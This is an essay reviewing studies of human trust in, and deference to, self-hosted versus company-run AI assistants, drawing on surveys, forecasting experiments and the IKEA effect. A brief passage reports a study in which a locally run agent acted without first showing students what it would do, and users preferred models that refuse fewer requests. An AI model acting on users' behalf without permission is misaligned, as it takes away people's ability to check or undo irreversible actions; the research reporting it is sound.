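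Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named the role they gave the assistant most often. As a group, they thought making decisions for them was its third most common role, but it was the most common. After seeing the analysis, 19 said they wanted to ask it for decisions less often, and one wondered, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" However, 25 of the 52 thought they used AI about the right amount.

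The study measured what people asked for, not what they did with the replies. Asking for a verdict can be harmless or even useful. Cheng and colleagues point out that tossing a coin helps some people decide because they learn from their reaction to the result what they already wanted. A chatbot's advice could work the same way for someone who reads "you should resign" and feels dismayed. But unlike a coin, a chatbot gives confident reasons that fit her situation, so she may find it harder to treat the reply as only a prompt for her own thoughts.

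People seem to ask an AI for verdicts more readily than they ask another person. Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a decision with a language model that was described either as an AI or as another participant. Requests for a verdict made up 20.0% of messages to the partner described as an AI and 11.1% of messages to the one described as a participant. The model playing a human had different instructions, so some of the gap may come from how it replied.

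The 52 people had used ChatGPT or Claude, so we can't tell from their messages how people treat a model they host themselves. People might ask a self-hosted model more. Six of the 52 said they would tell AI systems less about their personal lives in future, and self-hosting removes much of the reason for holding back. The owner of a self-hosted assistant may ask it questions about his marriage that he would never send to a company.

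The model's own behaviour could have the opposite effect. Cheng and colleagues analysed another experiment, in which people used a chatbot for three weeks. Those whose chatbot always took their side or always challenged them asked for verdicts slightly more often (5.4% and 5.5% of messages) than those whose chatbot was balanced (4.4%). The small open-weight models in the study gave verdicts less often than the larger proprietary ones. When the researchers had each model first guess what the user wanted, the proprietary models guessed "a fast answer" 47% to 58% of the time, and the open-weight models at most 8%.

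The open-weight models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and most dated from 2024, so their size and age may explain the difference better than their openness does. A man running a small model on an old laptop might get fewer verdicts than the subscriber, but that difference may disappear if he buys a better machine and runs a large recent model.

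## Do people trust a self-hosted assistant differently from a company's service?

To show whether hosting affects trust, a study has to use the same model for the self-hosted assistant and the company's service, because people also react to the quality of the answers. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) used different models, and people found posts edited by Gemma3:4b, a small open-weight model, slightly less trustworthy than posts edited by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a company's model.

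No published experiment appears to have varied only where a model runs, or to have labelled identical answers as coming from a local, open-source or corporate model. The closest study is a survey at a German university.

### One model under two names

*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 526 students and employees in spring 2025 at a university that had launched its own chatbot a few months earlier, with the university's name and colours on the page. Both this chatbot and ChatGPT used GPT-4o by default, so the survey came close to comparing one model under two names. The 116 people who used both at least once a month answered the same questions about each. Another 70 regularly used only the university's chatbot, and 217 regularly used only ChatGPT.

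| Average score out of 5 | University's chatbot, people who used both | ChatGPT, people who used both | University's chatbot, people who used only that | ChatGPT, people who used only that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| Made-up facts noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 | 3.40 | 3.75 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 | 2.47 | 3.17 |
| Caution about made-up facts | 4.18 | 4.13 | 4.29 | 4.10 |

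People who used both trusted the university's chatbot more, by about half a point. The effect size was 0.73, which is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of people's individual gaps. If those gaps follow a bell curve, roughly three in four people trusted the university's chatbot more. They also noticed fewer made-up facts in its answers and worried much less about privacy, though they found the two about equally useful. The trust gap was almost the same among the 68 people who had never switched the university's chatbot from GPT-4o to another model.

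They had some reason to worry less about privacy, because the university kept their chats out of model training and had them processed within the European Union. It is less clear that they had any reason to expect fewer mistakes. Hannig and colleagues asked both chatbots 50 questions that tend to attract popular misconceptions. The university's chatbot gave 25 false answers and ChatGPT gave 19. The researchers take this as a sign that people may have trusted the university's chatbot too much.

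But a gap of six answers could easily be chance. The two chatbots together gave false answers 44% of the time. If both were equally prone to error, the standard error of the difference between their rates would be

√(0.44 × 0.56 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.099

The difference was 0.12, or about 1.2 standard errors. If the two sets of answers were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 23% of the time. Both chatbots got the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would be better. The test would have needed about 265 questions for each chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. So the university's chatbot may have been no worse than ChatGPT. Its users had the impression that it made fewer mistakes, but the test gives no sign of that.

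They may have had that impression for reasons unrelated to the university's name. They used ChatGPT more often, so they had more chances to notice its mistakes. They also used it privately, although the survey asked them to think only of work or study. ChatGPT displayed a warning below the chat box that it can make mistakes, while the university's chatbot displayed one only on its login page. Hannig and colleagues suspect that both the university's branding and the lack of a warning in the chat window made people less alert.

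### Did they check less?

If people check a chatbot less when they trust it more, these users should have been less careful with the university's. They reported being about equally careful with both (4.18 and 4.13), but the scale could have missed a real difference. It combined three habits: deciding whether to use the chatbot based on how much accuracy matters, checking its answers elsewhere, and rewording prompts to get more reliable answers. People who reported one habit did not consistently report the others, so the scale's reliability was 0.40, when researchers usually want at least 0.7.

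People who trusted either chatbot more did not report being less careful with it (the correlations were −0.06 and −0.05). An unreliable scale would weaken any such link, but *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) offers another explanation, that people can check a chatbot routinely without distrusting it. It also notes that earlier research had not directly tested whether trust reduces checking in everyday conversations. The German survey is consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because nobody observed the checking. People may misremember how often they looked something up, much as Mosier's pilots misremembered their instruments.

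Trust can also change without much change in behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people in which the stronger warnings slightly lowered trust in an AI system but had little effect on how much its advice swayed people. A university's crest on an assistant might similarly raise trust without making its advice much more persuasive.

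### Was it the university's name?

The trust gap almost disappears when comparing people who used only one of the chatbots. Those who used only the university's rated their trust in it at 3.33, and those who used only ChatGPT rated theirs at 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who used both rated the university's chatbot higher, and ChatGPT lower, than each chatbot's exclusive users did. Rating the two in succession may have led them to exaggerate the contrast, and the survey always asked about the university's chatbot first. They may also have been different kinds of people from the exclusive users. Only 22 of these 116 people were students, compared with half of the full sample, and the researchers had recruited partly through the university chatbot's landing page. The differences in privacy concerns and noticed errors were smaller between the two groups of exclusive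 users, but remained.

If the name was responsible, the gap in trust between the chatbots should have been largest among people who trusted the university most. Hannig and colleagues expected this but did not find it. People who trusted the university more also trusted ChatGPT more, perhaps because some people are more trusting in general. The gap was also not reliably smaller among people who scored higher on a five-question test about the university's chatbot. One question asked whether the university had trained the models itself (it had not). About 15% of people got nothing right and 22% got everything right.

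So the university's name is a plausible explanation for the extra trust, but the survey did not separate its effect from those of the interface, the missing warning or the better privacy terms. Nor did it test self-hosting, because GPT-4o ran on Microsoft's servers in Sweden and a German computing centre supplied the few open-weight models that people could choose instead. The university controlled only the software around the models. Its employees were using their employer's chatbot, like the nurse whose hospital runs a model in the basement, but the university relied on other organisations' hardware.

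### What a label can change

Many researchers say they care who is behind a model. *LLMs as Research Tools* (Liao, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 816 published researchers between November 2023 and April 2024. Of the 655 who answered a question about the source of a model, 55% said it would change how they saw the model's benefits and risks. Of the 386 who chose to explain their answer, 228 preferred models from open-source or non-profit sources, 11 preferred models from companies and the rest expressed no preference.

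The researchers who preferred open-source or non-profit models mostly mentioned incentives, transparency and ethics. Some feared that a company would manipulate a model's output for profit, a concern close to Koralus's and Pistilli's. The few who preferred companies thought companies had more resources and would make better models. But people with strong views were probably more likely to write an explanation. Some respondents also used "open source" and "non-profit" interchangeably, and neither term means self-hosted. The survey measured opinions, not whether people would believe a non-profit's model when it was wrong.

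Experiments with other labels show that the stated source of a text can affect how people judge it. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated AI-written advice nearly half a standard deviation higher, for both quality and fit to the situation, when it was labelled "Expert" than when it had no label. Relabelling expert-written advice made comparatively little difference. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged comments, some with faulty reasoning. Among the 415 who remembered the label correctly, average trust was 3.69 for comments labelled as human and 2.88 for those labelled as AI, but the label made no significant difference to how confident people were.

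Telling people that an assistant runs on their own computer might affect their trust in its motives more than their trust in its competence. Unlike the label "expert", which implies knowledge of the subject, "local" gives no indication of whether the model can correctly identify which painkillers raise blood pressure. People could then be less suspicious when a local model recommends a particular brand of ibuprofen, but no more inclined to believe that ibuprofen is safe with the tablets they already take.

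An institution's name might even make people more careful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with different identities on community health workers in India, known as ASHAs. When the correct answer was clear, the workers accepted 57.1% of the wrong advice from a chatbot called ASHA-Bot, about the same as from the ordinary version. With a chatbot that presented itself as the health department's, they slowed down and became better at telling right advice from wrong. The researchers attribute this to its interface, so the department's name alone may not have been enough. Still, unlike the German survey, the study measured whether people accepted wrong advice.

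Seeing a model as a machine may also help people spot its mistakes. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people videos of about five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how a model produces text. In the second of two experiments, with 604 people, those who watched it were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

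People could learn the same lesson from self-hosting. Someone who has downloaded a model of several gigabytes, found that it doesn't fit in memory and tried a smaller one has little reason to think of the model as a companion. But if the man installed his model with one click and gave it a friendly name, he has learned less about it than a subscriber who watched the video.

### Privacy as a reason for trust

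The most obvious reason to trust a self-hosted assistant is that nobody else reads the conversation. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026), who works for the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 people in the United States who use AI assistants. They chose between hypothetical subscriptions that differed in price, whether staff reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. From their choices, Zou estimated that they would pay the most to avoid human review, $11.20 a month. A model that runs only on the user's laptop prevents staff review, training on the user's conversations, and sponsored content.

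Privacy may also make people trust an assistant more generally. In the German survey, people with fewer privacy concerns about a chatbot tended to trust it more, though the survey can't show which came first. The correlation between privacy concerns and trust was −0.48 for the university's chatbot and −0.35 for ChatGPT. If privacy does increase trust, this could be a problem for people who host their own models, because a private model can still give wrong advice about a drug such as ibuprofen. Someone who is right to trust the model on his laptop with his medical history may, without noticing, start trusting its medical advice for the same reason.

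People do not always believe that a local model is private. *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models* (Ngo, Nguyen Van and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatQDA, a system for researchers who analyse interviews. It ran on the device, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, so that confidential transcripts would not have to leave. Four researchers marked up a five-page transcript by hand, then spent an hour doing it with ChatQDA. Their privacy concerns averaged between 3.25 and 3.75 out of 5, depending on the question. One accepted that open models might protect data better in theory, but said that "in practice we can't know how developers use the information" and that a model might contain malicious code.

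These scores are higher than the 2.38 that people at the German university gave a chatbot whose models all ran on other organisations' servers. The two studies asked different questions, and four people are far too few for a proper comparison. But the German users could see a familiar crest, while Ngo's participants could not see that their data was staying on the device. Ngo and colleagues recommend an indicator showing that the program is making no network calls, and a way to check where the model file came from. Without features like these, local hosting may do little to increase trust among people who can't inspect the software themselves.

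The same four people were also wary of the system's output. They thought it was acceptable for finding relevant passages but not for interpreting them. One noticed that it had picked out eight passages but produced labels for ten. Their average rating for overall trust was 3.00. They had just done the same work by hand, so they could compare its answers with their own, and this may have contributed more to their scepticism than local hosting did. Ngo and colleagues did not test a company's chatbot for comparison.

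Running a model at home also doesn't remove the need to trust other people. In *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 71 people involved in supplying or using language models at work. Interviewees often trusted particular people and organisations as well as the system itself, and some relied on suppliers they were not in a position to trust. The man with the laptop also relies on suppliers, including the organisation that trained his model, whoever wrote the program that runs it, and perhaps a stranger who compressed the model to fit his machine. A member of r/LocalLLaMA, the forum for people who run models at home, was willing to trust files from Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub but not from "a random torrent."

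### People who run their own models

*Open AI in the Wild* gives the most detailed account of these people. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments that members of r/LocalLLaMA wrote between March 2023 and January 2025, then read a sample closely. The paper gives the sample size as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place, and as 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another. At least half of the people in the sample had commented only once, so the discussions depended heavily on a few enthusiastic members.

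Members wanted control partly because companies' services had been unreliable. One said that unannounced updates had broken their work, and another said that the same service gave wildly different outputs for an identical prompt. Privacy mattered especially for sensitive work, such as one member's use of a model in therapy. Some wanted a model that refused fewer requests, and others liked being able to experiment without paying for each attempt. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models work with) had cost $20 in electricity at home and would have cost $400 through the cheapest online service.

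They accepted considerable drawbacks in return. Members complained about confusing installation, poorer performance in some languages and the cost of handling very long texts. Even the savings were uncertain, since another member estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to break even with using OpenAI's models. People who put up with these problems presumably care a lot about controlling the system, but that doesn't mean they are more skeptical of its answers.

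There are some signs of healthy scepticism on the forum. When someone posted impressive test results for a model, experienced members suspected that the tests had been hand-picked, and others said they had tested highly praised models themselves and seen them fail. Osman thinks this kind of experience protects people. But these members were doubting a model's reputation in public, with other enthusiasts' help. The study doesn't show whether they also question a model's answer about a sore back when they are using it alone.

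Newer studies look at personal agents, which can send emails and change files as well as answer questions. The best known is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own machines, though the model it uses may run elsewhere. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) quotes a user who complained that "OpenClaw feels dumber than Claude even though it uses Claude". This is the reverse of the German finding, since the same model seemed worse under a different name. The user may have been right, because an agent adds its own instructions and tools, which can make the results worse.

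Other OpenClaw users in the same study did not find self-hosting reassuring. One called the agent "the worst privacy nightmare", which is understandable because it may have access to its owner's messages and files. Another had moved from self-hosting to a managed service and was glad to stop spending weekends on maintenance. People who switch for that reason may trust the assistant's answers as much as they did before.

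In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw for five assigned tasks, including finding a payment deadline in a folder, comparing internship offers and emailing a professor. The agent ran locally throughout, but the students' trust depended on the task. For the email, their trust was lowest (3.10 out of 5) and their wish for the agent to ask permission first was highest (4.65). They worried less about having it check the files for a graded assignment, where more was at stake but they could verify the result before anything happened.

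Students also disliked the agent acting without first showing them what it would do, even when they considered the result a success. On this evidence, being able to check or undo an action mattered a great deal to them, and local hosting did not reassure them about an email they could not take back. However, no group used a company's agent for comparison, and the students worked on the researchers' computer with invented documents. People whose own inboxes are at risk might be more careful, or might be so used to the agent that they no longer check what it does.

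### Who chooses to own a model?

Even if a large survey found that people who host their own models are more sceptical, it would not show that self-hosting made them sceptical. They chose to self-host, and many probably already had technical skills and doubts about AI companies. They might be just as sceptical of ChatGPT.

Suppose that people who choose to run their own model accept 4 out of 10 wrong answers from any assistant, while other people accept 6. A survey would show that owners accept a third fewer wrong answers, even though owning a model had changed nothing. If owning a model made them more trusting, so that they accepted 5 instead of 4, the survey could even hide that harm, because owners would still accept fewer wrong answers than other people.

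Technical people may not start out more sceptical of AI. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who knew more about AI were more likely to follow an AI system's advice, even though this meant moving away from what experts had said. Knowing how a model works may give people good reasons to use it as well as reasons to doubt it. If this pattern also holds for people who run models at home, a survey could make ownership look harmful even if it had no effect.

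The same problem affects comparisons between companies. In Zou's survey, 76% of the people who used Claude ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 41% of those who had heard of it but did not use it. Zou concludes that people come to trust it through use. That may be partly true, but people who already trusted it were probably more likely to try it, and disappointed users may have stopped using it and been counted as non-users. Similarly, a survey of people who run their own models would miss everyone who gave up, who might have had the lowest opinion of the answers.

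Adjusting for age, education and technical skill would help, but it would leave unmeasured differences, such as a dislike of being told what to do. Random assignment would remove those differences too, provided that everyone in the experiment wanted to run a model at home. Researchers could set up a home model for half of them immediately, have the other half use the same model on a company's servers for the first three months, and count how many planted mistakes each group accepted in that time.

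## Does being able to adjust a system make people check it more or follow it more?

The man with the laptop can adjust his model more than the subscriber can adjust hers. Osman hopes that people who tinker with their models become harder to fool. But tinkering could also make them more comfortable with a model that is no more accurate than before.

Researchers distinguish outcome control, the ability to change a system's answer, from process control, the ability to change how it produces answers. Anyone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen has complete outcome control, because they decide whether to take the tablet. The man has more process control than the subscriber, but not more outcome control. Most of the research is about outcome control, and it mostly uses forecasting models instead of chatbots. It tests whether being able to adjust a system matters, but doesn't directly test the effect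 of hosting one.

### Forecasts that people can change

The best-known experiments are in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose 2015 paper showed people abandoning an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The researchers asked 288 people to forecast the percentile scores of 20 high school students on a maths test, where 70 would mean that a student had done better than about 70% of test-takers. People saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could also use the forecasts of a statistical model that had the same nine facts, and were told that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

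One group chose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own, and 32% chose the model. In a second group, people who chose the model could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. In a third group, they could overrule the model on 10 of the 20 students, and 73% chose it.

People didn't use all the control they had. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 4.71 on average. Of those who could overrule 10 forecasts, only 39% overruled all 10.

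In a later experiment with 816 people, Dietvorst and colleagues varied how far people could move each forecast.

| Change allowed to each forecast | Share who chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

People valued being able to adjust a forecast by 2 percentiles about as much as being able to adjust it by 10. The published version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* interprets this as a desire for some control over the forecasts rather than for more control.

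Following the model was a good idea here because it was more accurate than the participants. In a fourth experiment, people who chose to rely on their own judgment were off by 24.50 percentiles on average, compared with 18.20 for those who used the model unchanged. People who could change the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles did about as well as the unchanged model (17.90), and people who could change them as much as they liked did worse (20.25). In the second experiment, where people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, letting them overrule half of the model's forecasts raised the share who chose to use it from 47% to 77%. But the group's forecasts were no better on average, partly because people made such large changes.

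### How much of this is trust?

The jump from 32% to 76% probably exaggerates how much more people trusted the model, because choosing it meant different things in the two groups. Someone might think the model is good overall but be sure it has misjudged two or three students. Choosing the model means giving up any say over those students if she can't change its forecasts, but not if she can. Some of the extra people who chose the model may have wanted a mixture of its forecasts and their own. In the fourth experiment, a mixture was the most popular choice in every group.

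This explanation works less well for people who could move a forecast by only 2 percentiles. If the model placed a student 30 percentiles too high, they could only reduce the error to 28. Such a small adjustment couldn't correct a serious mistake, but being allowed to make it still raised the share of people who chose the model from 47% to 68%. It seems to have given them only reassurance.

In the fourth experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues also tested how people react to learning of a system's mistakes. They assigned 818 people a method for making 10 forecasts, then told them their average error. People who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged became less satisfied with the method and less confident in it, while those who could change the forecasts did not, although their results were no better. When everyone then chose a method for 10 more forecasts, 30% of those who had been able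 to make changes chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of the others.

One complication is that people who couldn't change the forecasts made none of their own and only looked at the model's. The others got some practice at forecasting, which may have taught them how hard the task was and made the model's errors seem more forgivable.

Still, this casts some doubt on the idea that hobbyists learn caution by watching their models fail. The 2015 experiments suggested that they would rely on a model less after seeing it invent citations, but the fourth experiment suggests that they may forgive the model if they feel able to do something about the problem. Adding "never invent a citation" to the instructions could give them that feeling even if the instruction doesn't work.

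### Changing the right answers

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the main test with a different task, forecasting how many bicycles people would hire in a given hour. Of the participants who could not change the model's forecasts, 51.1% chose to use them, compared with 73.9% of those who could move each forecast by up to 50 bicycles.

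Half of the 280 participants also saw graphs of how the model worked, such as how its forecast changed with the temperature. The graphs made little difference. Of those who saw them, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not, a gap that could easily be chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, and people may not have studied the graphs. But permission to change the model clearly did more to persuade people to use it than information about how it worked.

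People with more control also made smaller errors. They were off by 128.3 bicycles on average if they couldn't change the model's forecasts, 109.5 if they could change them a little and 100.0 if they could change them freely. But the model's own average error was about 80, so even people who could change the forecasts freely would generally have done better to use them unchanged.

Bohlen and colleagues are more hopeful about people's changes. They point out that 68 participants beat the model and that 67 of these had seen its forecasts, which suggests to them that people could spot and correct its shortcomings. But luck would probably produce a similar result. About 165 people saw the forecasts and were free to change them, so roughly 41% of them beat the model. Someone who nudged each of 20 forecasts up or down at random would also beat it a little less than half the time.

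Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, looked more closely at which answers people change. Their 292 participants chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from another person. Two thirds preferred the algorithm, even though the person was equally accurate. Being able to monitor and adjust the recommendations raised the preference for the algorithm by 7 percentage points, much less than in the other experiments. But people were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate, and the decisions became less accurate overall.

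This result is worse for owners than a simple increase in reliance would be. Being able to overrule a model helps only if owners do it mostly when the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 yes-or-no answers, 20 of them wrong, and its owner reverses 30. If he picks them at random, he will on average correct 6 wrong answers and spoil 24 right ones, lowering the score from 80 to 62. Just to keep the score at 80, half of his reversals would have to correct mistakes, so he would need to find 15 of the 20.

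There is less evidence on process control, which is the kind the man with the laptop has. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) let people decide how to build a forecasting model. People were less averse to using the model when they chose the algorithm that would learn from the data, but not when they chose which facts it would consider. Letting people control both how the model was built and its forecasts reduced their aversion no more than either kind of control alone. Cheng and Chouldechova only partly reproduced the earlier findings about changing forecasts, so the size of that effect is less certain than the two German and American experiments make it look.

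Choosing among ready-made models may have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports earlier research in which people who could choose and set up a forecasting model were more satisfied and made fewer changes to its forecasts. They did not always choose the best model, but they were often good at avoiding the worst. That is useful for someone browsing a library of open-weight models, but he may check more carefully when he picks the model than when it answers questions about his back.

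### The illusion of control

Business software raised the same problem decades ago. What-if analysis lets a manager type in a plan, see what it would cost, change something and look again. For example, she can see how hiring five more people in March would affect a factory's costs. The software works out the consequences of her plan but does not suggest a better one.

A manager could easily overestimate how much the software helped her. Suppose she chooses one of 10 staffing levels for each of six months, which gives a million possible plans. She tries 50 and picks the cheapest. The software seems to be helping because the cost has come down since her first attempt, but she has compared only plans she thought of herself and doesn't know how much cheaper the others might be. She might even turn down a formula that would find a cheaper one.

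Psychologists call this kind of mistake an illusion of control, an expectation of success that rises with a person's involvement and exceeds what the facts warrant. Kahai, Solieri and Felo (1998), in *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control*, tested what produces it in users of decision software. Taking an active part in building the model and entering the data raised users' expectations of success, as did familiarity with the software and the situation. These higher expectations did not come with better decisions.

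They were, however, associated with a better mood, greater satisfaction and less desire to think further before deciding. The last is close to what worries people about deference. Kahai and colleagues also found that people with higher expectations were more eager to refine their existing model but less eager to create another.

Hobbyists do a lot of refining. After an evening spent adjusting his model's instructions, the man may have higher hopes for its answers and less patience for thinking about them. He would also feel that he had been careful, since he had just spent the whole evening on it. But the software in this experiment was a decision aid from the 1990s that did calculations, and it couldn't argue back or invent a reference. Involvement here also meant building a model and entering data for one particular decision, which is more than writing "be concise" in a settings box. (Becoming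 attached to something because one made it is a separate matter from expecting it to succeed, though the two probably often occur together.)

### Making a chatbot's answers shorter

One experiment, *Shorter and Simpler* (Lee, Hua and colleagues, 2025), tested customisation with an actual chatbot. (This is a different Lee from the one who surveyed knowledge workers.) The researchers had 194 people ask Google's Gemini four health questions. Gemini had options for modifying a response, such as making it shorter or longer. The researchers told one group to customise the responses, invited another to explore the options if they wanted to, and gave a third no customisation options.

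Lee and colleagues expected people who customised Gemini's answers to feel more in control, find Gemini more credible as a result, and so be less inclined to check what it told them. Those who customised the answers did feel more in control, and people who felt more in control found Gemini more credible, but finding it credible did not make them less likely to say they would check. Feeling in control was also separately linked to a stronger intention to check the facts.

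There are therefore two routes by which a sense of control might affect checking, and a simple sum shows how they combine:

effect of control on checking = direct effect + (effect of control on credibility × effect of credibility on checking)

In this experiment the direct effect was positive. The last term, credibility's effect on checking, was roughly zero, so the product was too, however much more credible Gemini seemed. If credibility did reduce checking in some other setting, the product would be negative and could cancel the direct effect or outweigh it, in which case the same button would make people check less.

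It is encouraging that only the helpful route showed up, but there are reasons for caution. Lee and colleagues chose controversial health questions that might make people suspect misinformation, and people are probably more willing to check answers to those than to an ordinary question about a sore back. The researchers could assign people to customise or not, but they couldn't assign a feeling of control, so the people who felt in control may simply have been confident, active people who check things anyway. The analysis accounted for how often people used such chatbots and how much they trusted them, but not for every difference of this kind.

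Most importantly, the experiment measured whether people intended to check, not whether they did. People who have just used a chatbot in a study about health information may like to think of themselves as people who check. Checking also takes more effort than intending to, because it means getting up to find the leaflet.

The customisation was also very slight. Making an answer shorter doesn't make it more accurate, and could easily make it less useful. If the subscriber asked for a shorter answer about ibuprofen, she would feel more in control of it, but it might leave out the warning about blood pressure that she needed.

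Newer experiments with language models do measure behaviour. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that planted false information in a model's responses and measured how much of it appeared in people's final answers. The experiment did not vary how much control participants had over the model. Combining this design with one that varies control would be fairly easy, since it would only require giving some participants a customise button.

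### Correcting a machine's mistakes

So far, control has mostly made people think better of a system, but making them correct its mistakes can make them think worse of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people 90 photographs in which a computer had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. In 18 of them, it had missed a face or boxed something else. All participants had to say whether each photograph had been marked correctly. About half also had to fix the mistakes by deleting wrong boxes and drawing new ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections.

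People who fixed the system's mistakes trusted it less and thought it was less accurate. This was true even when the system appeared to be learning, with its accuracy rising from 70% in the first round to 90% in the third. The effect on trust was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation between people.

Both groups had to spot the mistakes, so noticing them can't explain the difference. Honeycutt and colleagues think fixing a mistake takes time and effort, which makes it easier to remember than the many correct boxes. If so, people became warier without becoming better judges of the system. They underestimated its accuracy, which is also poor calibration.

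The finding has since become less certain. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested the effect of fixing mistakes separately from the effect of believing that the system would learn from the fixes. Among 107 people, the belief made no difference. People who fixed mistakes were more likely to think that the system had got worse over time, though it hadn't. Their trust and their estimates of its accuracy were not significantly different from other people's, although the paper's abstract describes both as lower. Two of the four groups were also carried over from the 2020 experiment, so this was not a fresh test.

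In two further experiments, the drop in trust did not appear. The system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants could replace these with the words they thought most relevant. The 144 online workers and 94 computing students trusted the system about equally whether or not they could do this. They also came to believe it was getting more accurate, although it was right 80% of the time throughout.

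Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the kind of correction matters. A photograph either has a face in it or it doesn't, so a wrong box is clearly a mistake. Choosing the five words that best show a passage is about history is partly a matter of opinion, so replacing the system's choices may feel more like teaching it to think as one does. This is plausible, but the researchers never varied the kind of correction within a single experiment, and the two tasks differed in other ways. Control over the text system can't explain people's belief that it was improving, because those who gave it no feedback believed the same thing.

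If the suggestion is right, what an owner adjusts matters a great deal. Catching invented citations is like correcting the boxes, since a paper either exists or it doesn't. Making a model less preachy, or making it write more like its owner, is closer to choosing the five words, and someone could do that for months without coming across a clear mistake.

### Control that brings in outside evidence

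The adjustments that only reassured people gave them nothing from outside the system to compare it with. Moving a forecast by 2 percentiles gave people no new information about the student. The manager with the what-if software could compare her plans only with one another, and Gemini's options produced the same answer at a different length. People looking at the photographs, however, could see for themselves where the faces were.

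A local model makes it easy to mistake more output for more evidence. Suppose the man asks his model about ibuprofen, asks again after turning down the randomness, and asks a third time after instructing it to act as a careful pharmacist. He gets three reassuring answers. If the model learned something false about blood pressure tablets in training, all three answers may repeat it, so their agreement is very weak evidence. He would learn more by reading the leaflet. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* found that the people with the highest overreliance frequently went back to the model's responses during the task, so returning to an answer is not a sign that someone is checking it.

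Outside evidence helps only if the person can use it. Sele and Chugunova say the balance between greater use and lower accuracy is likely to depend on how reliable the system is, how much expertise the person has, and whether they can see and understand the information behind its recommendations. The man can check whether a cited paper exists, but he is much less able to judge an explanation of how ibuprofen affects the kidneys, even though he owns the model.

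He does have one advantage over the subscriber, whose provider may change her chatbot after she tests it. If he tries his model on 50 questions about medicines and looks up the answers, the results will still apply next month, as long as he leaves the model and its settings alone. But each time he adjusts the model he loses some of this advantage, because he ran the tests before the change.

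## Do people overrate a tool they built, trained or paid for?

People who spend an evening adjusting an AI model may become attached to it and expect too much of it. Choosing the model, getting it running and repeatedly rewriting its instructions probably makes it feel more like theirs than it did when they downloaded it. If people overrate things that feel like theirs, they might defer to this model more than they would to a company's.

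Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine". It grows out of controlling a thing, knowing it intimately and investing oneself in it, according to Dalangin, Gordon and Roy (2024) in *Positive Interactions With Intelligent Technology Through Psychological Ownership*. Hobbyists have many such experiences, but subscribers can have them too, and companies have a reason to encourage the feeling. *Effect of freedom of customization on psychological ownership*, which discusses music streaming, describes proposals to let subscribers customise more so that the service feels like theirs. This may make them more loyal and willing to pay more.

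This feeling could increase deference in several ways. The man might think better of the model in general and so believe more of its answers. He might excuse its mistakes, for example by blaming an invented citation on his own badly worded question, and so lose less trust in it. And if he had bought an expensive graphics card and given up a month of evenings, he might not want to conclude that the answers are poor.

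### Boxes, cranes and Lego

The best-known evidence that people overvalue their own work comes from a study of storage boxes, not computers. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011), in *The IKEA effect*, had some students assemble a plain black IKEA box and let others inspect one that was already assembled. All 52 students then bid their own money for the box. The builders bid 78 cents on average, and the others bid 48 cents. The boxes were identical and nobody could customise them, so a better fit with the builders' tastes can't explain the difference.

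In another experiment, people folded paper cranes and frogs and bid an average of 23 cents to keep them. Other people bid 5 cents for the same ones, and 27 cents for ones that experts had made. The researchers also asked 14 students to fold cranes and guess what the average student would bid for them. They guessed 21 cents, slightly more than the 19 cents they bid themselves. It seems they were fond of their cranes and also overestimated how good they looked to other people.

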